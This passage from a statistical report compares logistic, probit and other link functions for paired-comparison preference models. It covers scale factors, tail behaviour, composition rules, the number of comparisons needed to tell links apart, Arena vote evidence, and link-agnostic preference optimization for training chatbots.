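Another option is to match the densities, which are the slopes of the two links and show how quickly a choice probability changes with score. The blog post *Logistic / Normal approximation* does this for three measures of error, and the resulting logistic scales correspond to factors between 1.60 and 1.63. These factors are better for studying small changes in score than for converting a table of scores.

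A gap of one percentage point usually matters little for predicting choices, but it can be large relative to the chance that a weak option wins. With the factor 1.702, a probit difference of 3 gives the weaker option a 0.13% chance under the probit link and a 0.60% chance under the logistic link. The absolute gap is under half a percentage point, but the logistic chance is more than four times the probit chance.

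### Which factor works best in simulations

Cho (2023) compared the scale factors in simulations of test-taking. The mathematics is close to that of paired comparisons. A correct answer counts as a win for the person over the question, and its probability depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

In the first simulation, Cho generated answers with the probit link and fitted the logistic model to them, using 100,000 artificial data sets per condition, each with 10,000 people and 10 questions. The scale factor that best aligned the fitted values with the true ones was 1.734 or 1.739 for right-or-wrong questions, depending on how Cho measured the error, and 1.746 or 1.753 for questions with five possible scores. All of these are above 1.702 and close to Savalei's 1.749. Cho had expected lower values because most of the data lie in the middle of the curve.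 The suggested explanation is that extreme cases, though rare, strongly affect the estimates.

Cho then tested whether a guesser could tell apart data generated by the two links. The guesser saw three data sets, two of them from the same model, and used a standard measure of the distance between distributions to pick out the matching pair. A score of 0 meant chance and 1 meant always right. For right-or-wrong questions and normally distributed abilities, the best scale factor was 1.71, and the guesser scored 0.002. With very skewed, heavy-tailed abilities, the best factor fell to 1.68 and the score rose to 0.077. Using 1.75 for that population raised the score to 0.307. The links were much easier to tell apart with five-point questions, for which the guesser scored 0.414 in the skewed population even at the best factor.

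Cho concludes that no single constant is best, and that analysts should leave the constant out of the logistic model unless they need to compare results across models. This seems right for preference scores too, though the simulations cover a fairly mild range. The average success rate on a right-or-wrong question ranged from about 18% to 82%, and the links are hardest to tell apart when choices are two-way and the population is symmetric. The results don't show what happens when much of the data is near-unanimous comparisons.

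### The ratio at each probability

Score differences are calculated from choice probabilities, so the relevant gap between the curves is the horizontal one. The table gives the score difference that each link assigns to a given choice probability, in the link's own units. The last two columns are for the recentred Gumbel-curve link, where the size of the difference depends on whether the favourite is listed first or second.

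| Favourite's share | Logit | Probit | Logit ÷ probit | Laplace | Cauchy | Gumbel curve, favourite first | Gumbel curve, favourite second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 3.08 | 1.88 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 | 3.91 | 31.8 | 4.23 | −1.89 |
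| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 | 6.21 | 318 | 6.54 | −2.30 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 3.72 | 2.48 | 8.52 | 3,183 | 8.84 | −2.59 |

No single scale factor is exact, because the values in the fourth column rise from 1.60 to 2.48 and keep rising beyond the table. They barely change between 55% and 75%, which is why the two links agreed so well on the three answers. Linacre notes that 1.7 is too high unless the average success rate is above about 85%.

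Multiplying probit scores by 1.702 gives a 99.99% preference a score of 6.33, compared with 9.21 under the logistic link. A logistic score of 6.33 corresponds to 99.82%, so the error is less than a fifth of a percentage point in probability but almost 3 units in score. Raising the factor to 1.975 makes the score for a 99% preference exact, but it gives a 75% preference a score of 1.33, which corresponds to a logistic probability of 79%. The factor needed to match the logistic score increases as the preference becomes more lopsided, so no single factor is accurate for both close and near-unanimous contests.

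The pattern is regular enough for a simple formula. Bowling and colleagues approximated the logistic difference that corresponds to a probit difference $d$ by

$$1.5976\,d + 0.07056\,d^3,$$

which reproduces the normal curve to within 0.00014 everywhere. Dividing by $d$ gives a ratio of about $1.60 + 0.07d^2$. At 99% this is 1.98, as in the table. Farther out it climbs too fast, reaching 2.57 at 99.99% where the true ratio is 2.48. An error that large in the score hardly shows in the probability, which is the same problem again.

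The ratio of the score difference that produces a 99.9% preference to the one that produces a 75% preference allows the links to be compared regardless of units. It is 4.6 for the probit link, 6.3 for the logistic, 9.0 for the Laplace and 318 for the Cauchy. The logistic link, often described as heavy-tailed, has heavier tails than the probit but far lighter tails than the Cauchy.

The recentred Gumbel curve has one heavy tail and one light tail. As the favourite's win probability approaches 1, its lead grows much as it does under the logistic link if the favourite is listed first, but even more slowly than under the probit link if it is listed second. At 99.99%, the two leads are 8.84 and 2.59, so for near-unanimous comparisons, the order in which the data file lists the two items can affect the estimated lead more than the comparison results do.

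### How scores grow near unanimity

The climb in the ratio follows from how quickly each curve approaches 1. Let $q = 1 - p$ be the share of choices that go against the favourite, and let

$$L = \ln(1/q).$$

Every tenfold drop in $q$ adds $\ln 10$, or 2.30, to $L$.

For the logistic link, the score difference is

$$\ln\frac{p}{q} = L + \ln p.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, $\ln p$ approaches zero. At 99% it is −0.01, so above that the logistic difference is nearly equal to $L$. Each extra nine in the percentage then adds about 2.30 to the logistic difference.

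The probit link takes one more step. The share going against the favourite is the area under the normal density beyond $d$. Since $t/d$ is at least 1 everywhere in that region,

$$q = \int_d^\infty \phi(t)\,dt < \int_d^\infty \frac{t}{d}\,\phi(t)\,dt = \frac{\phi(d)}{d} = \frac{e^{-d^2/2}}{d\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

When $d$ is large, almost all of the area lies just beyond $d$, so the two sides are nearly equal. Taking logs gives

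$$d^2 \approx 2L - 2\ln(d\sqrt{2\pi}).$$

The second term grows much more slowly than the first, so the probit difference grows like $\sqrt{2L}$. The approximation is slow to become accurate. At 99.99% it gives 4.29, while the true value is 3.72. Putting $d = \sqrt{2L}$ into the correction term gives a better one,

$$d \approx \sqrt{2L - \ln(4\pi L)},$$

which comes to 3.70. *Quantile function expansion using regularly varying functions* (2017) attributes this version to Ledford and Tawn.

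The logistic difference grows in proportion to $L$, and the probit difference grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$. Their ratio therefore grows without limit, so no single scale factor works for all probabilities.

The same approach gives the other tails. The Laplace difference is exactly $L - \ln 2$, which is about $\ln 2$ less than the logistic difference in the tail. The Cauchy difference is close to $1/(\pi q)$, so each tenfold drop in $q$ multiplies it by about ten. For the recentred Gumbel curve, the difference is close to $L - 0.37$ when the favourite is listed first and exactly $\ln(L/\ln 2)$ when it is listed second.

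If 10 people out of 1,000 choose the less popular option and nine of them change their minds, agreement rises from 99% to 99.9%. The next table shows the size of this change in raw units and then as the equivalent move away from an even split.

| Link | Score gained from 99% to 99.9% | Same gain as going from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.76 | 78% |
| Logistic | 2.31 | 91% |
| Laplace | 2.30 | 95% |
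| Cauchy | 286 | 99.9% |

Raising the favourite's share from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91% under the logistic link, but only as much as raising it from 50% to 78% under the probit link. A further rise to 99.99% adds 2.30 on the logistic scale and only 0.63 on the probit scale. The logistic link therefore gives gains near 100% more weight, relative to gains near 50%, than the probit link does.

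Two link functions can match closely in the middle of the curve and still differ in the tails. Mudholkar and George (1978), in *A remark on the shape of the logistic distribution*, showed that the logistic distribution is much closer to a Student t distribution with nine degrees of freedom than to a normal one. The t distribution is a bell curve with adjustable tails, and at nine degrees of freedom its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, equals the logistic's. After rescaling to the same standard deviation, it assigns a score difference of 4.51 to a 99% preference and 6.87 to a 99.9% one, against 4.60 and 6.91 for the logistic. But its tail follows a power law, so the two diverge at more extreme preferences. At 99.99% the t distribution gives 9.61 and the logistic 9.21, and the gap keeps growing beyond that.

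### The conversion function

An exact conversion has to go through the probability. Take a logistic score difference $s$, find the choice probability it implies, and then find the probit difference that implies the same probability:

$$h(s) = \Phi^{-1}(\sigma(s)).$$

This is the conversion function $h$. A scale factor replaces it with the straight line $s/c$.

| Logistic difference $s$ | Choice probability | Probit difference $h(s)$ | Added by the last unit |
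|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.179 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.670 | 0.491 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.097 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.473 | 0.376 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.811 | 0.337 |

The function $h$, which converts logistic units into probit units, always rises, but each logistic unit further from zero converts into fewer probit units than the one before. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it is 0.627 (1/1.596), so $h$ is concave above zero and convex below. Both links are symmetric, which means that $h(-s) = -h(s)$ and that strong dislikes shrink in the same way as strong likes.

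Van Zwet (1964), in *Convex Transformations of Random Variables*, states that the reverse conversion, from probit to logistic, is convex above zero, and leaves the proof as an exercise in repeated differentiation. Since the inverse of an increasing convex function is concave, $h$ is concave everywhere above zero, including between the values in the table.

The proof is short. The reverse conversion is $g(z) = \ln\big(\Phi(z)/(1-\Phi(z))\big)$, with slope

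$$g'(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)(1-\Phi(z))}.$$

Differentiating the log of this slope shows that the slope rises wherever the following quantity is positive:

$$k(z) = \phi(z)\big(2\Phi(z) - 1\big) - z\,\Phi(z)\big(1-\Phi(z)\big).$$

At $z = 0$, $k$ is zero, and it returns to zero as $z$ goes to infinity. Most of the terms in its derivative cancel, leaving

$$k'(z) = 2\phi(z)^2 - \Phi(z)\big(1 - \Phi(z)\big).$$

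This expression is 0.068 at zero, then falls, changes sign once and stays negative. So $k$ rises from zero and then falls back towards it but stays positive, which means $g'$ increases for all positive $z$.

Van Zwet used this kind of convexity to define when one symmetric distribution has heavier tails than another. Lawrence (1975), in *Inequalities of s-Ordered Distributions*, defined a weaker ordering that requires only that the ratio $g(z)/z$ rise as $z$ moves away from zero. The fourth column of the table of inverse-link values lists this ratio. The ratio always rises for a convex curve through the origin, so it increases from 1.60 to 2.48 without dipping between the rows.

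Concavity has an effect that no scale factor can produce. Two improvements, both measured against the same reference option, illustrate this. One raises support for an outcome from 50% to 90%, and the other raises it from 90% to 99%.

| Improvement | Logistic gain | Probit gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| From 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 1.04 |

The second improvement is larger than the first under the logistic link but smaller under the probit link. Multiplying a column by a positive constant changes both entries in the same proportion, so it can't reverse their order. Such reversals are why changing the link can change the winner when several people's scores are added.

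The conversion preserves the predictions for the comparisons that produced the scores, but not generally for other comparisons. Suppose two outcomes have logistic scores of 4 and 2, both from comparisons with a reference option at zero. The corresponding probit scores are 2.10 and 1.18, a gap of 0.92, whereas converting the logistic gap of 2 directly gives 1.18. The two links agree on how each outcome compares with the reference option, but they disagree on how often the higher-scoring outcome is preferred to the other. The logistic link predicts 88% and the probit link 82%, and determining which is closer would require new data about that pair.

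### Scores are measured in units of noise

Changing the link or the amount of noise in a person's choices stretches or compresses scores. A fitted score difference estimates $(u_i - u_j)/\tau$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the person's underlying utilities for the two options and $\tau$ is the scale of that noise. Kordas makes the same point about regression coefficients, which can be estimated from choices only as a ratio to the standard deviation of the error.

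Suppose two groups prefer X to Y equally strongly, but the noise in the second group's answers has twice the scale. If the first group chooses X 90% of the time, its logistic score difference is 2.20. The second group's is half that, 1.10, so it chooses X 75% of the time. With normal noise, the difference falls from 1.28 to 0.64, and the second group chooses X 74% of the time. The score difference halves under either link because it is divided by the noise scale before the link is applied.

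When one group's scores are half the other's, doubling them is the right correction only if that group chooses less consistently. The choices alone can't show whether it does or whether it cares less about the outcomes. Multiplying both groups' scores by a universal factor such as 1.702 doesn't help, because one group's scores are still half the other's. Some analysts rescale each group's scores so that the gap between two fixed outcomes is always 1, but this removes the effect of noise only if that gap matters equally to both groups.

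The noise in a group's votes includes differences in private taste, so an "erratic" group is not necessarily careless. If its members each know exactly what they want but want different things, its scores are compressed just as a distracted group's are.

Extra noise often has a different shape from the noise already there. Suppose people choose according to the logistic link, and fatigue adds normal noise with standard deviation $\omega$ to each comparison. Crooks (2007), in *Logistic approximation to the logistic-normal integral*, shows that the result is close to another logistic curve, with all differences divided by

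$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi\omega^2}{8}}.$$

Adding normal noise with variance $\omega^2$ to the score difference in a logistic model has approximately the same effect on the average preference probability as dividing the difference by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\omega^2/8}$. The error in the probability is less than 0.02. To derive this divisor, we use the first scale factor above to replace the logistic curve with a normal one that has the same slope at zero and variance $8/\pi$, add $\omega^2$ to that variance, and convert back to a logistic curve. With $\omega = 2$, the divisor is 1.60, so a 90% preference drops to about 80%. For the probit link, the calculation is exact and the divisor is $\sqrt{1 + \omega^2}$.

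Lapses of attention are worse, because no single divisor describes their effect, even within one group. Suppose people flip a coin in 2% of comparisons and otherwise choose as before. A 75% preference becomes 74.5%, and its score difference shrinks by about 2% under either link. A 99.9% preference becomes 98.9%. Its logistic difference falls from 6.91 to 4.50, a loss of 35%, and its probit difference falls from 3.09 to 2.29, a loss of 26%. The strongest preferences shrink the most, and they shrink more on the logistic scale, which gives extreme probabilities larger score differences relative to moderate ones.

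The choice of link also interacts with differences in noise between groups. Suppose again that two groups have the same underlying preferences, that one is twice as noisy, and that the logistic model is correct. On an issue where the consistent group is 99% in favour, the noisy group is 91% in favour. The logistic differences are 4.60 and 2.30, so the consistent group counts twice as much when the scores are added. Converting the same percentages with the probit link gives 2.33 and 1.33, so the consistent group counts only 1.75 times as much. The advantage narrows because the probit link compresses the consistent group's scores more; the link does not correct for the other group's noise. If both groups were close to an even split, the ratio would be about 2 under both links.

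## Whether comparison data can reveal the right link

Whether comparison data can reveal the right link depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose a survey compares each of fifty outcomes only with the same status quo, whose score is fixed at zero. There are then fifty percentages to fit and fifty free scores. Under any increasing link $F$, giving each outcome the score $F^{-1}(p)$ reproduces its percentage $p$ exactly. The logistic, probit and Cauchy links therefore all fit perfectly, and adding respondents would make the percentages more precise but would not help distinguish the links.

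Testing a link function requires a closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and A against C. Under a given link, two of these comparisons determine the score gaps and so predict the result of the third. Cattelan's survey of six universities allows ten such checks because it has ten more comparisons than free scores.

### Composition rules

If A beats B with probability $p$ and B beats C with probability $q$, the composition rule adds the two score gaps and converts the total back into the probability that A beats C.

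Under the logistic link the odds multiply, so

$$P(\text{A over C}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1983 argument for this rule by Thomas Jech, in which A and C can be compared only through B. If A beats B and B beats C, Jech counts a win for A. If C beats B and B beats A, he counts a win for C. He ignores the other results, where A and C both beat B or both lose to B. The formula above gives A's share of the counted wins. Jech called the rule the only correct way to compare two records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument is appealing, but it depends on ignoring the other results.

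The probit rule has no simpler form than its definition:

$$P(\text{A over C}) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

For the Laplace link, take $p$ and $q$ of at least 1/2, with score gaps $x$ and $y$. Then $1-p = \tfrac12 e^{-x}$ and $1-q = \tfrac12 e^{-y}$. The chance that C beats A is $\tfrac12 e^{-(x+y)}$, which equals twice the product of the other two upset chances:

$$P(\text{A over C}) = 1 - 2(1-p)(1-q).$$

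The first column of predictions below shows how often A would beat C under each link, in a chain where A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The second column shows how often A would beat B when they have a common rival, C, whom A beats 99% of the time and B beats 90% of the time.

| Link | Chain: A over C | Common rival: A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 59.0% |
| Probit | 99.5% | 85.2% |
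| Logistic | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Laplace | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Cauchy | 94.9% | 98.9% |

The chain predictions differ a lot in how often C wins, even though they look close together. In 1,000 comparisons of A and C, C wins about 5 times under the probit link, 12 times under the logistic and 20 times under the Laplace.

The order of the links reverses in the second column. A link with long tails needs a large score gap to get from 90% to 99%, so it puts A far above B, while the linear link needs only a small gap.

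### Which links predict more extreme results

In *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, Latta (1979) used composition rules to order the links. One link is more extreme than another if, given the same probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C, both above one half, it predicts a higher probability that A beats C. Links with short tails tend to be more extreme, and Thurstone–Mosteller is more extreme than Bradley–Terry. Latta also proved that any composition rule satisfying a few basic axioms comes from some model of the form $F(s_i - s_j)$.

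The result for the probit and logistic links follows from the shape of the conversion function $h$, which turns a logistic gap into the probit gap with the same probability. Since $h$ is concave above zero and $h(0) = 0$,

$$h(x + y) \le h(x) + h(y).$$

The right-hand side is the probit link's gap for the whole chain. The left-hand side is the probit gap that would match the logistic link's prediction. In the 90% chain, each logistic gap of 2.20 converts to a probit gap of 1.28, and two of those add up to 2.56. The logistic total of 4.39 converts to only 2.25, so the probit link predicts a more lopsided result.

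The ordering is partial, so some pairs of links have no overall order. Occasional random answers are enough to produce such a pair. Suppose people follow the probit link but flip a coin in 2% of comparisons. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, this model predicts that 90.8% prefer A to C, while the plain logistic link predicts 90.0%. If both preferences are 90% instead, the model's prediction is lower than the logistic link's, at 98.6% against 98.8%.

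Some results would rule out every symmetric, increasing link. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gap between A and C is larger than either of the other two gaps, so A has to beat C more than 70% of the time. If a large sample confirmed that A beats C only 65% of the time, no set of scores would fit under any of these links.

### How much of the link a chain can fix

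Under any link, equal win probabilities mean equal score gaps, so an experimenter can measure score gaps in equal steps without choosing a link. If each answer in a series beats the next 60% of the time, two answers ten places apart are ten equal steps apart in score. Comparing those two directly shows the win probability that the true link gives for a gap of that size.

| Steps apart | Probit | Logistic | Laplace |
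|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 89.7% | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 94.6% |

This ladder measures the link only at whole numbers of steps, but ladders with finer steps measure it at points in between. In the limit, the choices determine the whole curve up to its unit, by the same additivity argument that gave Yellott's uniqueness result.

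The argument holds only for score gaps that occur in the data. If the strongest preference in a study is 90%, additivity determines the link only up to 90%, and links that agree up to that point can differ in any way beyond it. The score gap for a 99% preference then depends on the assumed formula.

Even dozens of near-unanimous comparisons with a single reference option, such as 99% preferences, provide no information about the tail of the link unless people also compare the other options with each other.

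A measured covariate can also set the unit for score gaps. If one answer comes with a discount that varies continuously, the analyst can express the gaps in units of the discount. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) does this when the noise distribution is unknown, by setting the effect of one continuous covariate to 1. The covariate also has to cover the right range. In the paper's toy example, it shifts every comparison by 2 to 5 units in either direction, while the options' own scores differ by 1. If the noise is small, the covariate then decides every comparison, and the choices look the same whether the options differ by 1 or by 0.5.

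### How many comparisons it takes

The usual formula for testing a single proportion shows how hard the logistic and probit links are to tell apart. Suppose we already know that A beats B and B beats C exactly 90% of the time. The logistic link predicts $p_0 = 0.988$ for the third pair and the probit link predicts $p_1 = 0.995$. For a two-sided test of the logistic prediction at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of rejecting it if the probit link is true, the number of comparisons needed is

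$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}550.$$

In a sample of that size, we would expect C to win about 19 times under the logistic link and 8 times under the probit link, so the test depends on a difference of about eleven upsets.

The required number depends heavily on how lopsided the first two comparisons are:

| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit | Comparisons of A and C needed |
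|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 735,000 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 5,300 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,550 |
| 95% | 99.72% | 99.95% | 2,900 |

A chain of two 90% preferences requires close to the fewest comparisons to tell the two links apart. Weaker preferences require more because the two predictions nearly coincide, and stronger ones do because upsets become too rare. The three-answer example from the start of the report, with 62% and 77% for the first two pairs, would need more than 20,000 comparisons of A and C, but it had 100.

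In practice, the first two percentages must be estimated too. With samples of the same size for all three pairs, this raises the requirement to about 2,100 comparisons per pair, or more than 6,000 in total.

The common-rival design appears to need far fewer comparisons. If we know that A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, about 170 comparisons of A and B can separate the logistic prediction of 91.7% from the probit prediction of 85.2%. If we must also estimate those two rates, and use equal samples for all three pairs, we need about 1,400 comparisons per pair, mainly because the 99% is hard to estimate precisely enough. But many studies already have large samples of comparisons with a reference option. The test that would require the least new data from them is a few hundred direct comparisons between a very popular option and a fairly popular one.

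These figures assume independent votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of Arena votes in 2024 was 1.71 times what the binomial distribution predicts. The same excess would raise a requirement of 1,550 comparisons to about 2,650.

### What real choices have shown

According to Yellott, Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that the logistic and probit models make virtually identical predictions for pairs. Both models also fitted Dawkins's extensive data very well, so a large dataset is not always enough to separate them. Drawing on Burke and Zinnes's *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965), Yellott defines two theories as equivalent if no possible result of an experiment could favour one over the other. The logistic and probit links are not equivalent in this sense, but most experiments are too small to separate them.

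In a 1976 comparison on five data sets, Thurstone's Case III, a normal model that gives each option its own noise variance, failed to account for the choices when the scale included any extreme stimuli. A model based on the beta distribution, which allows skew, fitted all five data sets, and it fitted best where Case III fitted worst. This is evidence against normal noise in the tails, but it doesn't specifically support the logistic link.

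Statisticians have studied the same problem in ordinary yes-or-no regressions, where measured covariates provide the scale. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, summarizes two attempts. In 1967, Chambers and Cox built two tests, one with the logistic model as the null hypothesis and one with the probit model. Their simulations showed that both tests need fairly large samples. In 2010, Chen and Tsurumi compared five standard measures of fit. None was much use when the outcomes were split about evenly between yes and no. With uneven splits, only two worked, and those needed at least 1,000 observations. The poor results at even splits fit the calculation above, in which comparisons near 50% carry almost no information about the link.

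Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually fit data similarly well, relying on Chambers and Cox and on a 1992 paper by Stern, whose title asks whether all such models are "empirically equivalent".

Yamasaki estimated the link curve itself rather than choosing between two formulas. The method first fits the scores using the logistic link. It then sorts the pairs by predicted score gap and replaces the logistic curve with the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates. These two steps can be repeated, but too many rounds lead to overfitting.

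Yamasaki fitted a link curve to data from one season each of Premier League football (20 teams, 380 matches), Major League Baseball (30 teams, 2,430 games) and men's professional tennis (457 players, 2,944 matches). In football and baseball, the fitted curve predicted win rates better than the logistic link only when the training data covered a small share of the pairs. Simulations suggest that such gains have little to do with whether the logistic link is correct. The ordinary model overfits when data are scarce, and a flatter curve reduces the resulting error. In tennis, the gains appeared over a wider range of training shares, which may mean that the logistic curve is somewhat wrong there, though Yamasaki says this is difficult to verify with real data.

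*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives as one reason to prefer the logistic link to the normal one that its heavier tails fit real data better. It cites a 2001 paper by Ulf Böckenholt for this claim and does not test it in that passage. Arena votes offer more direct evidence. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from the pair's direct contests with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against those opponents. If the logistic rule holds, a line fitted to these two sets of log-odds has slope 1. For unrelated models, the slope was 0.99.

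The result for closely matched models is more informative than the overall slope, which could hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the true link were probit and two nearly equal models each beat a shared opponent about 84% of the time. In log-odds, the probit curve is steeper at 84% than at 50%, so the indirect route would exaggerate the gap between the two models and the slope would be about 0.88. Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.08 for the closest fifth of unrelated pairs. The departure from 1 is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the probit prediction and suggests tails at least as heavy as the logistic's.

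### When a chain fails for other reasons

Data that violate the composition rule do not show that the link is wrong, because other departures from the model can shift the third comparison as much as changing the link does.

Random answers are one example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a language model that, with probability $\alpha$, picks between two items by a fair coin flip and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model:

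$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

If a chooser flips a coin in a fraction $\alpha$ of comparisons, no preference can exceed $1 - \alpha/2$. With a logistic link and $\alpha = 0.02$, a chain of two 90% preferences gives 98.0% for the third pair, the same as the Laplace link without coin flips. With a probit link, coin flips in about 1.6% of comparisons lower the prediction to 98.8%, the same as the logistic link without coin flips. An analyst who sees 98.8% therefore can't tell from that chain alone whether the link is logistic or probit with occasional coin flips.

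Correlated noise has the opposite effect. On Arena, the log-odds were 1.12 times as large as the scores implied for two models from the same lab, and 1.26 times as large for two sizes of the same generation. If these factors also applied to a large gap, a logistic prediction of 98.8% would become 99.3% for models from the same lab and 99.6% for two sizes of the same generation. The 99.6% exceeds the probit link's 99.5%, even though the link for unrelated pairs is still logistic.

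The same problem may affect reward models, whose training data often pair two answers from one chatbot. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone.

Testing the link on several loops of comparisons that differ in how similar the options are helps distinguish a wrong link from correlated noise. Errors from a wrong link should depend on the size of the score gaps, while errors from correlated noise should depend on which options are alike. If the link can vary freely from pair to pair, as long as equally good options split 50–50, the choices reveal little more than which option in each pair is better.

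### Training a chatbot without choosing a link

Reward-model data rarely contain closed loops of comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that each answer to a prompt typically appears in just one comparison, whereas a chatbot on Arena is compared with many others. Any information about the link must therefore come from patterns the model learns across prompts.

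Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to train a chatbot on such data while leaving the link unknown. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers want answers with high scores $r(x,y)$ but also limit how far the new chatbot may drift from the old one. With the usual measure of drift, the best new chatbot $\pi^*$ satisfies

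$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the limit is tighter. Taking logs, the score gap between two answers is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0 \mid x)}\right].$$

Each candidate chatbot therefore implies a score gap for every pair of answers, up to an unknown unit $\beta$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, applies the logistic link to this gap and maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices. Kallus allows the link to be any increasing function, which absorbs $\beta$. Developers then set $\beta$ after training by choosing how much drift to allow.

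Additivity again makes this possible. Kallus proves that the choices determine the scores, up to a unit and a per-prompt constant, if the data-generating process can produce all three comparisons among three answers to the same prompt, over a rich enough range of score gaps. The sample need not contain all three comparisons for any one prompt, but if it doesn't, the chatbot must generalize well enough to connect comparisons from different prompts.

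Kallus develops three learners:

- PSPO (profiled) fits the best increasing curve for each candidate chatbot, with the same kind of algorithm that Yamasaki used, and then improves the chatbot given that curve. Kallus proves that it reaches the right answer with enough data, but not how quickly.
- OSPO (orthogonalized) estimates the curve by smoothing the observed choices against the implied score gaps. Its construction makes small errors in the curve matter little for the chatbot, and Kallus derives a rate of convergence. The method can't tell the scores from their mirror image, so a final step checks that higher scores go with more wins.
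- RSPO (ranking) never estimates a curve. It compares pairs of comparisons and adjusts the chatbot so that the score gap is larger where the person chose the first answer than where the person chose the second. The version used in the experiments replaces this all-or-nothing criterion with a smooth logistic loss, so it brings back part of the assumption that the theory removes.

The first experiment used simulated data with ten possible actions per context. Kallus ran it 1,000 times, with 1,000 comparisons in each run. The true link was an equal mixture of two steep logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by a distance $s$. At $s = 0$ the link is logistic, and all the methods did well. As $s$ rose to 1.5, DPO got worse. RSPO was little affected by small departures from the logistic link but also got worse at large ones. PSPO did less well overall, but its performance stayed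 nearly constant. OSPO did best throughout.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. Kallus generated two answers to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and simulated choices from those scores with the same family of links. Averaged over four runs, DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic, and the three new methods declined less. Of these, RSPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because the experiment is small.

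The links in these experiments differ from each other much more than the logistic and probit do. At $s = 1.5$, the curve is almost flat around zero and then climbs steeply. If A is preferred to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, this curve implies that A is preferred to C 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% under the logistic link and 91% under the probit. The experiments show that a badly wrong link can harm training and that a learner can avoid much of the harm. They do not show that replacing the logistic link with the probit would make a noticeable difference, and since the choices were simulated, they provide no evidence about which link people follow.

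### Whether links that fit alike are interchangeable

If thousands of comparisons can't separate two links, the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting comparisons like those already in the data. For probabilities between 50% and 90%, the logistic and probit links give nearly the same predictions after rescaling, and a difference of one percentage point would change few decisions.

The conclusion also holds for ranking. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that, for most sets of scores, knowing the exact link only slightly reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of options, as long as no choice probability is close to 0 or 1. A method that only counts wins does almost as well as one that uses the exact link.

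Links that nearly agree on the observed comparisons can give very different predictions when extrapolated. Suppose each answer on a ladder beats the one below it 60% of the time, and the data contain only comparisons between answers one or two steps apart. The logistic and probit win probabilities for those comparisons differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. For answers fifteen steps apart, the logistic link predicts that the weaker answer wins about 1 in 440 comparisons, while the probit link predicts about 1 in 14,000.

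When people compare every outcome only with a reference option, all links fit the data equally well. This equal fit is also no evidence that the spacing between scores is safe to use, and any rule that adds scores across people relies on that spacing.

Fitting a flexible curve does not remove the problem. Yamasaki's fitted curve gives the same prediction for every score gap larger than the largest one in the training data. It can also assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which leaves the log-likelihood undefined if the outcome given probability 0 occurs.

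Another response is to do without a link. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong link can bias Bradley–Terry scores, and instead define scores directly from the choice probabilities. One such score is the Borda score, an answer's average chance of beating the others. In the three-answer example, this is 73.5% for A, 57.5% for B and 19% for C.

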